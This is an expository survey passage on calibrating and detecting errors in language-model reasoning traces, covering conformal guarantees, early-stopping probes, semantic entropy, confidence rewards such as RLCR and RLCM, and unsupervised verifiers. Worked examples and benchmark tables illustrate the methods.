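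A low error rate per step can still produce a high error rate per trace, especially when traces are long. If each of 20 steps independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of traces would contain at least one error. The model also determines how long the trace runs, and may write several more pages rechecking a right answer it has already reached. A rule that checks after every step whether to stop has another chance to stop too early at each check.

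Four recent constructions deal with this by defining one failure event for the whole trace and bounding its probability on a new trace. The steps within a trace can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the traces themselves are exchangeable. Each construction defines the failure event differently, so what a user can conclude from the bound also differs.

### Removing claims without breaking the argument

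In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed splitting a model's output into separate claims, scoring each one and deleting those with low confidence. This suits a biography, where most facts don't depend on each other, but in an argument it can delete a step that later steps need. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, where the claim that p² is even is valid only if the text keeps the earlier claim that p² = 2q².

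Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore set a stricter standard. An ordered list of claims is coherently factual if a reader can deduce every claim from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. GPT-4 splits the output into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rest on it.
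2. Each claim gets a risk score, which is higher the less often the claim reappears in five alternative outputs for the same question.
3. For every possible threshold, keep the claims whose risk does not exceed it, then remove any claim that has lost an ancestor, meaning a claim it rests on directly or indirectly.
4. For each calibration output, find the lowest threshold at which the remaining claims are no longer coherently factual.
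5. Apply split conformal prediction to these values to get a cutoff. For a new output, return the claims kept at the highest threshold below the cutoff.

They prove that the returned claims are coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. The proof applies the rank argument to the values from step 4 and needs only exchangeability, so the guarantee holds even if the graphs are bad. They also prove that the probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), but this bound requires that the graphs are valid and that every output contains an error.

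The quality of the graphs still matters because some labels depend on them. For what Rubin-Toles and colleagues call gold labels, human annotators judged whole sets of claims. For the cheaper silver labels, they judged each claim on the assumption that its ancestors were true. A set then passed if it contained no failed claims and included all of its claims' ancestors, so an error in the graph can make the label wrong. When the calibration labels are silver, the theorem bounds failures as defined by those labels, and how well they match human judgement of the whole argument has to be measured.

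On competition problems from the MATH dataset, factuality stayed within the theoretical bounds, with silver labels for calibration and gold labels for testing. On FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems with only silver labels, Rubin-Toles and colleagues report some miscalibration. In their small direct check of the graphs, all ten from GPT-4o met their definition, compared with four of ten from Llama-3.1-70B. They leave "deducible" undefined because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

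At 90% factuality on MATH, the method kept close to 80% of GPT-4's claims, which the abstract gives as "80% or more". Mohri and Hashimoto's method missed its target when judged by coherent factuality. The calibration set had only 50 examples. If they were independent draws without tied scores, the Beta law from the previous section implies that the true factuality varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

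The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the output reaches a final answer. An empty output counts as coherently factual, and so does a sound argument that stops halfway. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. Partial arguments can still be useful. When GPT completed solutions from the claims kept at α = 0.05, its error rate was 10%, compared with 28% from the question alone and 26% from claims filtered one by one.

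These outputs were ordinary worked solutions, short enough to fit in queries of at most 2,000 tokens. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for the longer ones. The theorem would also hold for a trace of 60,000 tokens, but nobody has shown that the graphs and labels would be good enough at that length.

### Keeping the trace up to the first error

Cheung and colleagues developed CROP, which doesn't use a graph. It takes any score for the risk that a step is wrong and returns the longest initial run of steps in which no score exceeds a threshold. A person or another model then reviews the remaining steps.

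In one example, the problem is to find the chance of drawing a water card from a collection of 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards after the owner loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The first two steps correctly calculate that there are 90 cards at the start and 32 water cards after the loss. The third step adds the 14 new cards to 90 without subtracting the 8 lost cards, and gets 104. This step's score is 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP returns the first two steps. The last step gives the wrong answer, 31%, but its score is 0.000 because it follows correctly from the step before, so a filter that checked each step only by its own score would have kept it.

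A failure occurs when the returned prefix contains at least one step annotated as wrong. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the prefix, so it never removes an error, and conformal risk control therefore applies. Cheung and colleagues prove that the probability of failure, averaged over calibration sets and new traces, is at most α. The proof requires that the traces are exchangeable and that the scoring rule and candidate thresholds are fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels.

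They tested CROP on six datasets with step labels, calibrating separately on each. The best scores usually used a process reward model, a language model trained to grade individual steps. With a limit of 5%, between 4.3% and 5.1% of returned prefixes contained an annotated error. The share of steps kept varied far more, from 21.8% on PRMBench, where almost every trace contains an error, to 97.2% on a set of arithmetic problems, where about one trace in twelve does. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps, while accepting or rejecting whole traces at the same limit kept 77.9%.

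A user who knows more about a trace may face a much higher risk than 5%. In the arithmetic and GSM8K data together, 9.7% of the prefixes from traces with ten or more steps contained an error. Among traces that had an error somewhere, CROP stopped too late and included the error in 30% to 38%, depending on where the first error was. This is compatible with the theorem because only 14% of all traces had an error, and a third of 14% is about 5%.

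The annotations define what counts as an "error". For GSM8K, a stronger language model labeled the steps, and the people who released the labels did not report how often a human would disagree with them. PRM800K has human labels. The bound applies to agreement with the labels, whether they come from a model or from humans, so similar results on the two datasets are not evidence that their labels are equally accurate.

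Cheung and colleagues also prove that a score's AUROC does not determine how much of a trace it can keep. For example, a trace might have two right steps followed by a wrong one. Scores of 0.7, 0 and 0.8 and scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 both have a perfect AUROC, because both rank the wrong step highest. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the first set keeps no steps and the second keeps two.

Only experiments can show whether certified prefixes help to repair wrong answers. Four language models tried to solve the arithmetic and GSM8K problems from different starting material. The CROP prefix gave higher accuracy than the best alternative in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with it on both datasets, possibly because a model of the same family wrote the original traces and Llama tends to repeat their mistakes.

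In one experiment, the researchers deliberately broke exchangeability by training the score and setting the threshold on arithmetic, then applying both to GSM8K. The share of prefixes with an error rose to 14.8%, almost three times the limit. When they went from GSM8K to arithmetic instead, the share was 5.1%, but no theorem guaranteed that result.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

CROP works on finished traces, so it cannot save the cost of writing them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, aim to stop a model once more steps are unlikely to change its answer. They picture the trace as a tree that grows with each new idea and stops growing when the model only repeats itself. The text does not show this tree directly, so they estimate its state with probes:

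1. Let the model write full-length traces and cut each one after every step. A step is a section between blank lines that contains "wait" or "but".
2. At each cut, make the model answer at once, and label the result. The "supervised" label records whether the answer is correct. The "consistent" label records whether it matches the answer at full length, which requires no answer key.
3. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the model's activations, averaged over the step.
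4. Use learn-then-test to choose a threshold for the probe's output, and stop a new trace when the output reaches it.

A third version uses another language model's judgement of whether a step attempts an answer and adds anything new.

For the consistent probe, a failure means stopping with a different answer from the one the model would give at full length. The theorem, adapted from learn-then-test, bounds the rate of these failures with a chosen probability over calibration sets. It does not guarantee that the answer is correct, because stopping with the same wrong answer the model would give at full length counts as a success.

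The supervised version's guarantee concerns a more useful event but is less well justified, because the calibration data contained only questions the model could eventually answer, while the test data also contained questions it never solved. As Wu and colleagues expected, this probe was overconfident in both of their settings.

The data came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions. The first 500 were used for training, the next 450 for calibration and the last 50 for testing. A random split would have made the questions exchangeable by design, but this split assumes that their order carries no information. On the test questions, the probes cut reasoning tokens by more than half for three reasoning models, and by up to 60%, with little loss of accuracy. Each test question accounts for two percentage points of accuracy, so a small loss would be hard to detect.

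The savings were much smaller on three other benchmarks, at most 20%. Wu and colleagues tested the supervised and consistent probes on these benchmarks with one of the models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They were the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; and MATH-500, a selection from MATH. On MATH-500, the probes did no better than cutting every trace at a fixed number of tokens.

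This drop does not contradict the theorem, which limits failures but does not guarantee any savings. It shows that 60% is a poor forecast of the savings on new kinds of questions. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the probes, because both figures are maxima, one over three models and the other over a single model, and the new traces may have contained less repetition to cut. Separating these causes would require training and calibrating a probe on each new benchmark and comparing its savings with those of the transferred probe.

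### A probe that adapts during the trace

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, try to make early stopping hold up better on new questions by letting the probe change while the model writes. The team overlaps with that of thought calibration. For each new question, the procedure starts from the same probe weights and repeats these operations after every step:

1. Compute the probe's score from the current activations.
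2. If the score reaches the threshold, stop and return the current answer.
3. Otherwise, treat the step as one at which the answer is not yet right, and adjust the weights slightly so that similar steps score lower.

After a long stretch of similar steps, a high score then suggests that something in the reasoning has changed. The starting weights are trained on 3,000 labeled questions to make the scores accurate after these adjustments. Learn-then-test sets the threshold afterward, using 1,000 other questions.

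Zhou and colleagues show that the proof still holds for a probe whose weights change as it runs, because the weights return to the same starting values before each question. The whole procedure is therefore one fixed function, with some randomness, applied separately to every question. They use learn-then-test with a fixed order of thresholds. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in that order passes, so the failure rate is at most the chosen limit with probability at least 95% over calibration sets. The proof requires calibration questions and new questions to be independent draws from the same population.

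The theorem works for any yes-or-no failure, including a wrong answer, but the experiments use a narrower definition of failure. Zhou and colleagues leave out every question that the model never answers correctly. They also label all steps after the first correct answer as correct, so stopping after the model has switched from the right answer to a wrong one does not count as a failure. A measured error rate of 10% means that, among questions with a correct answer somewhere in the full trace, 10% of traces stopped before it appeared. Users would see a higher share of wrong answers if the model never solves some questions.

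In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues claim "valid confidence estimates under distributional shift", and they name two kinds of shift. The first is the change in reasoning patterns between early and late parts of a trace, which the theorem covers because it treats the trace as a whole. The second is a change in the questions between development and use, which the theorem excludes by assuming a single population. They also warn in the appendix that changing the deployed procedure requires new calibration or an explicit correction.

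For new questions, the claim depends on measurements. The table gives results for a limit of 10%, with correctness labels. DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces, and the activations came from Qwen2.5-32B. The static probe is Wu and colleagues' design, retrained on the same data. The adaptive probe is the simpler of two versions and the one Zhou and colleagues recommend.

| Test questions | Static probe: steps saved | Static probe: error rate | Adaptive probe: steps saved | Adaptive probe: error rate |
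|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as calibration | 38.0% | 10.5% | 47.5% | 11.0% |
| MATH-500 | 24.8% | 0.8% | 63.7% | 2.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.3% | 27.0% | 71.5% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 15.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.9% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 5.6% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7% | 5.0% | 19.8% | 5.0% |

On GPQA, the adaptive probe's error rate was 30.0%, three times the 10% limit, in all ten repetitions with different random seeds. Chance in a small sample cannot explain this. Even if only 50 of the 198 questions had remained after the exclusions, 15 or more errors at a true rate of 10% would occur less than once in 10,000 samples. The other version of the adaptive probe had an error rate of 21.0%, still twice the limit. The 15% error rate on AIME 2024 is much weaker evidence, because it could be three errors among 20 questions, and three or more would occur about a third of the time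 at a true rate of 10%.

Adaptation also did not make the recommended probe safer than the static one: its error rate was higher on four of the five new benchmarks and equal on the fifth. Adaptation did increase savings, most clearly on MATH-500, where the static probe stopped far later than a 10% limit required and the adaptive probe stopped much earlier with little increase in error. But a user could not have predicted this result on MATH-500 or the opposite one on GPQA.

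GPQA also shows why savings alone are a bad measure of transfer. The static probe saved more there than on questions from its own source because it often stopped before the right answer had appeared. Wu and colleagues found that their consistent probe met its target on all three of their new benchmarks, but when Zhou and colleagues trained a static probe with the same kind of label, its error rate on GPQA was 32.8%. The experiments differed in models, training data and how they measured errors, so Wu and colleagues' result may well be correct, but it cannot be relied on elsewhere.

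Zhou and colleagues write that, without any shift, error rates at limits of 5% to 15% were slightly below the limit, but most of those in their table are slightly above it. With 1,000 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, learn-then-test should accept a threshold only if it produces at most about 84 errors, so the expected test error rate is near 8.4%. The average over ten seeds was 11.2%. The standard deviation between seeds was only 0.3 points. Drawing about 900 new test questions for each seed would have added about one point to that deviation, so the runs probably shared the same test set, and a single unlucky split could explain the high average. Repeating the experiment with new random splits would show whether the excess persists.

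## The signals that heuristic detectors read

The theorems in the last two sections hold for any score, so they cannot show whether a particular score detects errors well. That depends on where errors show up: in token probabilities, in disagreement among repeated attempts, in the model's stated confidence, or in its activations.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score combines the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Their product is the probability of the whole text. This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so detectors usually take the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product for a text of n tokens. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses this score as a baseline, together with a version that includes only the tokens of the final answer.

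Tokens that the model did not write can also be informative. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, compute two quantities at each step:

Chosen-token uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Entropy = −Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ

Here p is the probability of the chosen token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the chosen token has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has the other 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If a thousand alternatives share the 10% equally, the entropy is 1.02, although the chosen-token uncertainty is 0.09 in both cases. Some detectors use how entropy changes along the trace, and a later section examines one.

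These scores track error only if uncertainty about the answer appears as uncertainty about the next token, at the positions the score includes. Averaging over a long trace can hide that uncertainty. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 99%, the geometric mean is 0.990. Lowering five of them to 30%, where the reasoning could have gone another way, reduces the mean only to 0.984. The average also mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. A model that splits its probability between "so" and "therefore" gets a lower score, even though both words lead to the same answer.

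A score for the final answer alone has a different problem, because the trace has usually stated the answer already and the model only has to copy it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give this as the reason for the inflated confidence they found. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36. It still ranked the answers fairly well there, with an AUROC of 0.72, but on mathematics the AUROC was 0.52.

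### Agreement and semantic entropy

Repeated attempts avoid the copying problem because each one starts again from the question. The detector groups final answers that mean the same thing, and its confidence in an answer is the share of attempts in that answer's group. Numbers are easy to group, but for free text Zollo and colleagues use a rule that Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar published in 2023, which groups two answers together if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other.

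Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar also proposed semantic entropy, which applies the entropy formula to groups of answers instead of tokens. In the version that only counts attempts, it is

semantic entropy = −Σ₉ s₉ ln s₉,

where s₉ is the share of attempts in group g. It is 0 if all attempts agree. With ten attempts it is at most ln 10, or 2.30, when no two of them agree.

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 ten times. Three attempts end with "408", two with "the product is 408", one with "four hundred and eight", three with "418" and one with "398". If every wording had its own group, the entropy would be 1.50. Grouping by meaning leaves three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

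−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

Agreement is measured separately for each answer, whereas a question has a single semantic entropy. An attempt that ended in 418 has an agreement of 0.3, but the semantic entropy is 0.90 whichever attempt the user sees.

| Ten final answers | Right answer | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 six times, 418 three times, 398 once | 408 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
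| 408 six times, 418 four times | 408 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 408 ten times | 408 | 1 | 0 |
| 29 ten times | 28 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the scores for the question of how many days February had in 1900. Years divisible by four are leap years, but a century year is one only if it is divisible by 400, so the answer is 28. A model that always leaves out the exception answers 29. Its scores match those for ten correct products, and more attempts would not change them.

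Both scores therefore assume that right answers agree and wrong ones differ. This is plausible for arithmetic slips, which can produce many different answers, but not for a misconception that the model repeats. Zollo and colleagues measured agreement with 100 further attempts per question, across nine reasoning models. Agreement ranked answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.836. Its ECE was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on science and general-knowledge questions, so the assumption seems to hold less well for factual questions. Using fewer attempts also adds sampling error. If an answer's true share is 0.6, its share in ten attempts has a standard deviation of 0.15.

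### Confidence stated in words

A model prompted to state its confidence generates the number the same way it generates any other text. The number is informative only if training has linked stated confidence to how often similar answers are right.

The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives no such link. The model attempts many questions, and training makes attempts with a high reward more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on HotpotQA and then asked for its confidence. It answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, an ECE of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% would get the same three figures. Better prompting may not fix this. Zollo and colleagues chose the best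 of ten prompts for their models, and the average ECE was still 0.268.

### Probes on activations

A probe does not depend on what the model writes about itself. In its simplest form it computes

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where h is the list of activations at one position in the text. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise log loss on labelled answers. Because log loss is strictly proper, the best possible prediction is the share of right answers among all cases with the same activations.

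A probe works only if activations differ between right and wrong answers in a way that a simple function can detect, and if that difference carries over to new questions. It might instead learn that geometry questions are hard, so a later section compares probes with detectors that use only the text. A probe predicts whatever label its training data contain. If the label records whether two attempts agree, the probe should give high confidence to a wrong answer that the model repeats, such as 29 days in February 1900.

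### Rewarding the model for stating the true probability

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated confidence counts. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

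Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The model's choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise. Stating the true probability therefore earns the highest average reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, saying 70% earns 0.49 on average, while saying 100% earns 0.40.

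If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This requires the correctness term. If the reward were only −(q − c)², a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn the maximum reward of zero.

Log loss cannot replace the squared error, even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − ln 2 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated at 0%, would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score is safe only if, at every stated confidence q, its penalty for a right answer exceeds its penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness. For the squared error, the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For log loss, it grows without limit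 as q approaches zero.

The theorem describes the policy that maximizes the reward, and training may not reach it. The true probability also depends on what information the model can use. If nothing available to the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the best policy is to state its overall accuracy every time, as the constant detector does.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in two separate runs, one on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and the other on 15,000 mathematics problems. A third of the HotpotQA questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked both. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence score. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, and with a separate language model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers. "Out of domain"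 is the average over six other datasets for the HotpotQA run and five for the mathematics run.

| Training questions and method | Accuracy in domain | AUROC in domain | ECE in domain | Accuracy out of domain | AUROC out of domain | ECE out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
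| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, separate judge | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration in domain with almost no loss of accuracy. Out of domain, it was still better calibrated than the alternatives, but its average calibration gap of 21 to 25 points was too large to treat its confidence scores as probabilities. In the HotpotQA run, its ranking of answers transferred almost unchanged, but its calibration did not. On mathematics, the separate judge ranked answers better than RLCR in domain, and RLCR was only slightly better out of domain.

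The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis. The HotpotQA model's ECE was 0.09 when Damani and colleagues left out the analysis at test time. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write an analysis only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) got worse results with RLCR in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On five sets of mathematics problems, the average ECE was 0.189, compared with 0.130 for a model with ordinary training and a probe. On the science questions of GPQA, it was 0.517. The model answered only 17.3% of those questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a fault in the output format may have contributed. Wang and colleagues also varied the weight of the squared-error term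 and found that improving calibration tended to lower accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to models that reach the maximum in training.

### Rewarding a margin between good and bad stages of a trace

Wang and colleagues suspected that matching a probability at every answer is too noisy a target for reinforcement learning. Their alternative, RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), rewards the model when a probe can tell the promising stages of a trace from the unpromising ones:

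1. Cut each trace at several points, make the model answer several times from each cut, and record the share of right answers.
2. Train a small probe to predict this share from the activations at the cut, using log loss.
3. Call a cut good if at least half of its answers are right, and bad otherwise. The margin is the probe's mean confidence at the good cuts minus its mean confidence at the bad ones, with a missing group counting as zero.
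4. Reward the model with 1 or −1 for its final answer plus a small multiple of the margin.

For example, suppose the shares of right answers at four cuts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The margin is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. Lowering every confidence by 0.2 would leave the margin unchanged, as it would a correlation, so the margin measures separation, not calibration. If all the cuts in a trace are good, the margin is the mean confidence, which is highest when the probe reports 100% at every cut, even if only 80% of the answers are right. No result like the one for RLCR therefore applies here. Any calibration has to come from the probe, which keeps learning from log loss while the reward changes the underlying model.

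On the five sets of mathematics problems, RLCM had an average ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.130 for ordinary training with a probe and 0.101 for the starting model with a probe. Its accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training. The improvement was largest on the hardest problems, where ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.061 on AIME 2024 and from 0.195 to 0.123 on AIME 2025. On AMC, an easier contest, it rose from 0.045 to 0.070. Outside mathematics, ECE fell from 0.130 to 0.051 on programming problems but only from 0.054 to 0.044 on GPQA. Ordinary training with a probe also had most of RLCM's large advantage over RLCR on GPQA, so most of that advantage cannot be due to the margin.

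Wang and colleagues also tried other rewards with the same kind of probe. A squared-error penalty at the final answer alone gave an ECE of 0.224 on AIME 2024. Applying the penalty at the intermediate cuts reduced this to 0.064, and replacing it with the margin gave 0.061. Nearly all of the gain on that test came from using the intermediate cuts. The margin helped more on AIME 2025, where it reduced ECE from 0.171 to 0.123.

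A margin should mostly affect how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, but the main comparison doesn't report AUROC, which measures this. Voting among several attempts gives indirect evidence about ranking. Weighting each vote by its confidence raised average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% with RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% with ordinary training, but lowered it slightly with RLCR.

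### Learning confidence from pairs of unlabelled answers

RLCR and RLCM need correctness labels, and measuring agreement takes many attempts at each new question. BASC (binary agreement for self-consistency calibration), developed by Zollo and colleagues, needs no labels. It needs as few as two attempts at each question during calibration, and only one at each new question after that.

For a given question and first answer, let S be the probability that another attempt would give the same answer. Estimating S for one question takes many attempts, but estimating the average of S over a large group of questions takes only one more attempt per question. Let B be 1 if the second answer agrees with the first and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of B is S, so the average of B over the group is close to the average of S. For example, if 100 questions have first answers with similar token probabilities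 and the second attempt agrees for 70 of them, the average of S in this group is about 70%, even though S is unknown for each question.

BASC first trains a probe to predict B from the activations at the end of the first attempt, or uses an existing score such as token probability. It then takes fresh pairs of answers and uses isotonic regression to fit a non-decreasing step function from the score to B. The confidence for a new answer is the height of the step at that answer's score, so no other input is required.

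Zollo and colleagues show that the resulting confidence becomes calibrated to S for any population as the number of pairs grows, provided that calibration and new questions are drawn independently from that population. The earlier result that rules out such a guarantee for smooth recalibration does not apply here, because a step function has finitely many values. The bound shrinks slowly, roughly with the inverse sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many. They acknowledge that the bound is not tight at the sample sizes they used.

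The guarantee also concerns agreement, not correctness. If C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer, then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|.

More pairs reduce the first term on the right. The second term is the gap between accuracy and agreement at a given confidence, and unlabelled answers give no information about it. For example, two attempts at the February question would both end in 29, and BASC would count this agreement as evidence for high confidence.

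Zollo and colleagues tested the method on 36 combinations of model and dataset, with 400 unlabelled questions for calibration in each:

| Score | Labels needed | Attempts per new question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probability | No | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a probe, two attempts per calibration question | No | 1 | 0.083 | 0.685 |
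| BASC with a probe, five attempts per training question | No | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Same procedure with correctness labels | Yes | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 attempts | No | 101 | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Token probability, recalibrated to predict agreement, had a lower ECE than agreement itself. It is still the worse detector because it is much less able to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Pooling many questions probably averages out cases where agreement is too high or too low, which improves calibration but doesn't help find errors.

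The method also worked less well when calibration and test questions came from different datasets. With two sets of mathematics problems, BASC on token probability had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the raw probabilities' 0.101. The version with a probe reached 0.095. With sets of science and general-knowledge questions, its ECE was 0.157, about half that of raw token probability.

### Similarity, distance and magnitude

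A detector can also compare a new case with the examples it learned from. Allen Schmaltz (2025), of the company Reexpress AI, describes a method of this kind in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*. The method is a classifier built on a language model's activations, and Schmaltz claims its estimates are "remarkably robust" to changes in the data. The classifier can be used as a detector if its two classes are "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong".

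A classifier normally gives each class i a number zᵢ and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(zᵢ) / Σ꜀ exp(z꜀). Schmaltz replaces this with

SDMᵢ = (2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ꜀ (2 + q)^(d·z꜀).

The three quantities come from a small network that compresses the activations:

- Similarity, q, is the number of nearest training examples, counted outwards until the first exception, that the classifier got right and that have the same predicted class as the new case.
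- Distance, d, runs from 0 to 1. It compares the new case's distance to its nearest training example with the same distance for calibration examples, and is 0 if the new case is farther away than all of them in some class.
- Magnitude, zᵢ, is the classifier's usual output.

Suppose z is 2 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". Softmax gives "right" a probability of 88%. With d = 1, the SDM formula gives 80% if the nearest training example is an exception, and 99.99% if the first exception comes after 98 matches. With d = 0, it gives 50% whatever the other values are, so a case unlike anything in the calibration data cannot get high confidence.

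Schmaltz combines similarity with the SDM output into a single number and looks for a cutoff on the calibration set. Among the examples above the cutoff, at least 95% of those in each class must have an SDM output of 95% or more for their true class. The detector accepts a new case if its combined number is above the cutoff and its output passes the threshold for its predicted class. If no cutoff meets this requirement, the detector rejects every case.

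Schmaltz sketches a proof of one part of this. The threshold for each class is the value that 95% of that class reach, and the detector accepts a case if it reaches the threshold for exactly one class. Schmaltz claims that if new cases are drawn independently from the population that determined the thresholds, then on average at least 95% of the accepted cases of each true class are classified correctly.

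The claim holds when there are two classes and both thresholds are above one half. The two outputs add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed their thresholds. In each true class, the right output passes in at least 95% of cases and the wrong one in at most 5%, so accuracy is still at least 95% after dropping the cases where neither passes.

The sketch requires only that thresholds be above 1/C, where C is the number of classes, which is not enough with three classes. Suppose 96% of the cases in class 1 have outputs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other 4% have 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the thresholds for classes 1 and 2 are both 0.4 and the third is higher, two classes pass in the first group, so the detector rejects those cases. It accepts only the other 4%, all of which are misclassified as class 2. The later *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) requires thresholds above one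 half, which removes the problem. The experiments at 95% satisfy that condition.

The proof does not cover the full procedure. The conformal argument requires a score fixed before anyone looks at the calibration set, but the procedure uses that set to choose among trained networks, scale the distances and search for the cutoff. In the later paper, Schmaltz says only that the selected region approximately meets the assumptions.

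The proof also doesn't cover how often a given verdict is wrong, which is the error rate that matters most to a user. Suppose 90% of the accepted cases are wrong answers, and the detector classifies 95% of each class correctly. Among 1,000 accepted cases, it would label 95 of the 100 right answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones as "right". Only 68% of its "right" verdicts would be correct. Schmaltz also aims for 95% accuracy among cases with the same verdict, but describes that aim as empirically motivated.

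Only experiments support the claim that the method is robust to new kinds of data, since the proof assumes that the population stays the same. In one test in the later paper, Schmaltz trained the classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and then applied it to social media posts, which differ in topic, style and length. Other tests used a fact-checking task and texts with their words in random order. Schmaltz reports that the method was more robust than existing ways of calibrating softmax outputs. These are classification tasks, so the results are weak evidence about errors in long reasoning traces.

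The formula lowers confidence when a new case lies far from the training data or when the classifier made mistakes on nearby examples, so the method should catch shifts that cause either. A question about February 1900 could lie close to questions about February 1904 and 1908, for which 29 is the right answer. If the classifier had judged those answers correctly, similarity would be high and distance close to 1, and the detector could accept 29 for 1900, when the right answer is 28.

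## Scores on held-out questions

Most of the detectors in the previous section have no theorem that bounds their errors, so the evidence for them is empirical. It is usually a score on held-out questions, which are questions not used to build the detector. The score estimates how well the detector will do on more questions of the same kind, provided the held-out questions were really new to it and there were enough of them.

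### Keeping the test questions separate

A sound evaluation first divides the questions into a training set, a calibration set and a test set, and keeps all traces for a question in the same set. The researchers then:

1. build the detector on the training set, using part of that set to choose between versions;
2. use the calibration set to rescale the scores and set the threshold;
3. write down everything else that could change the result, such as the prompt, the grading rule, the measure and the treatment of faulty outputs;
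4. open the test set, compute the result once and report it.

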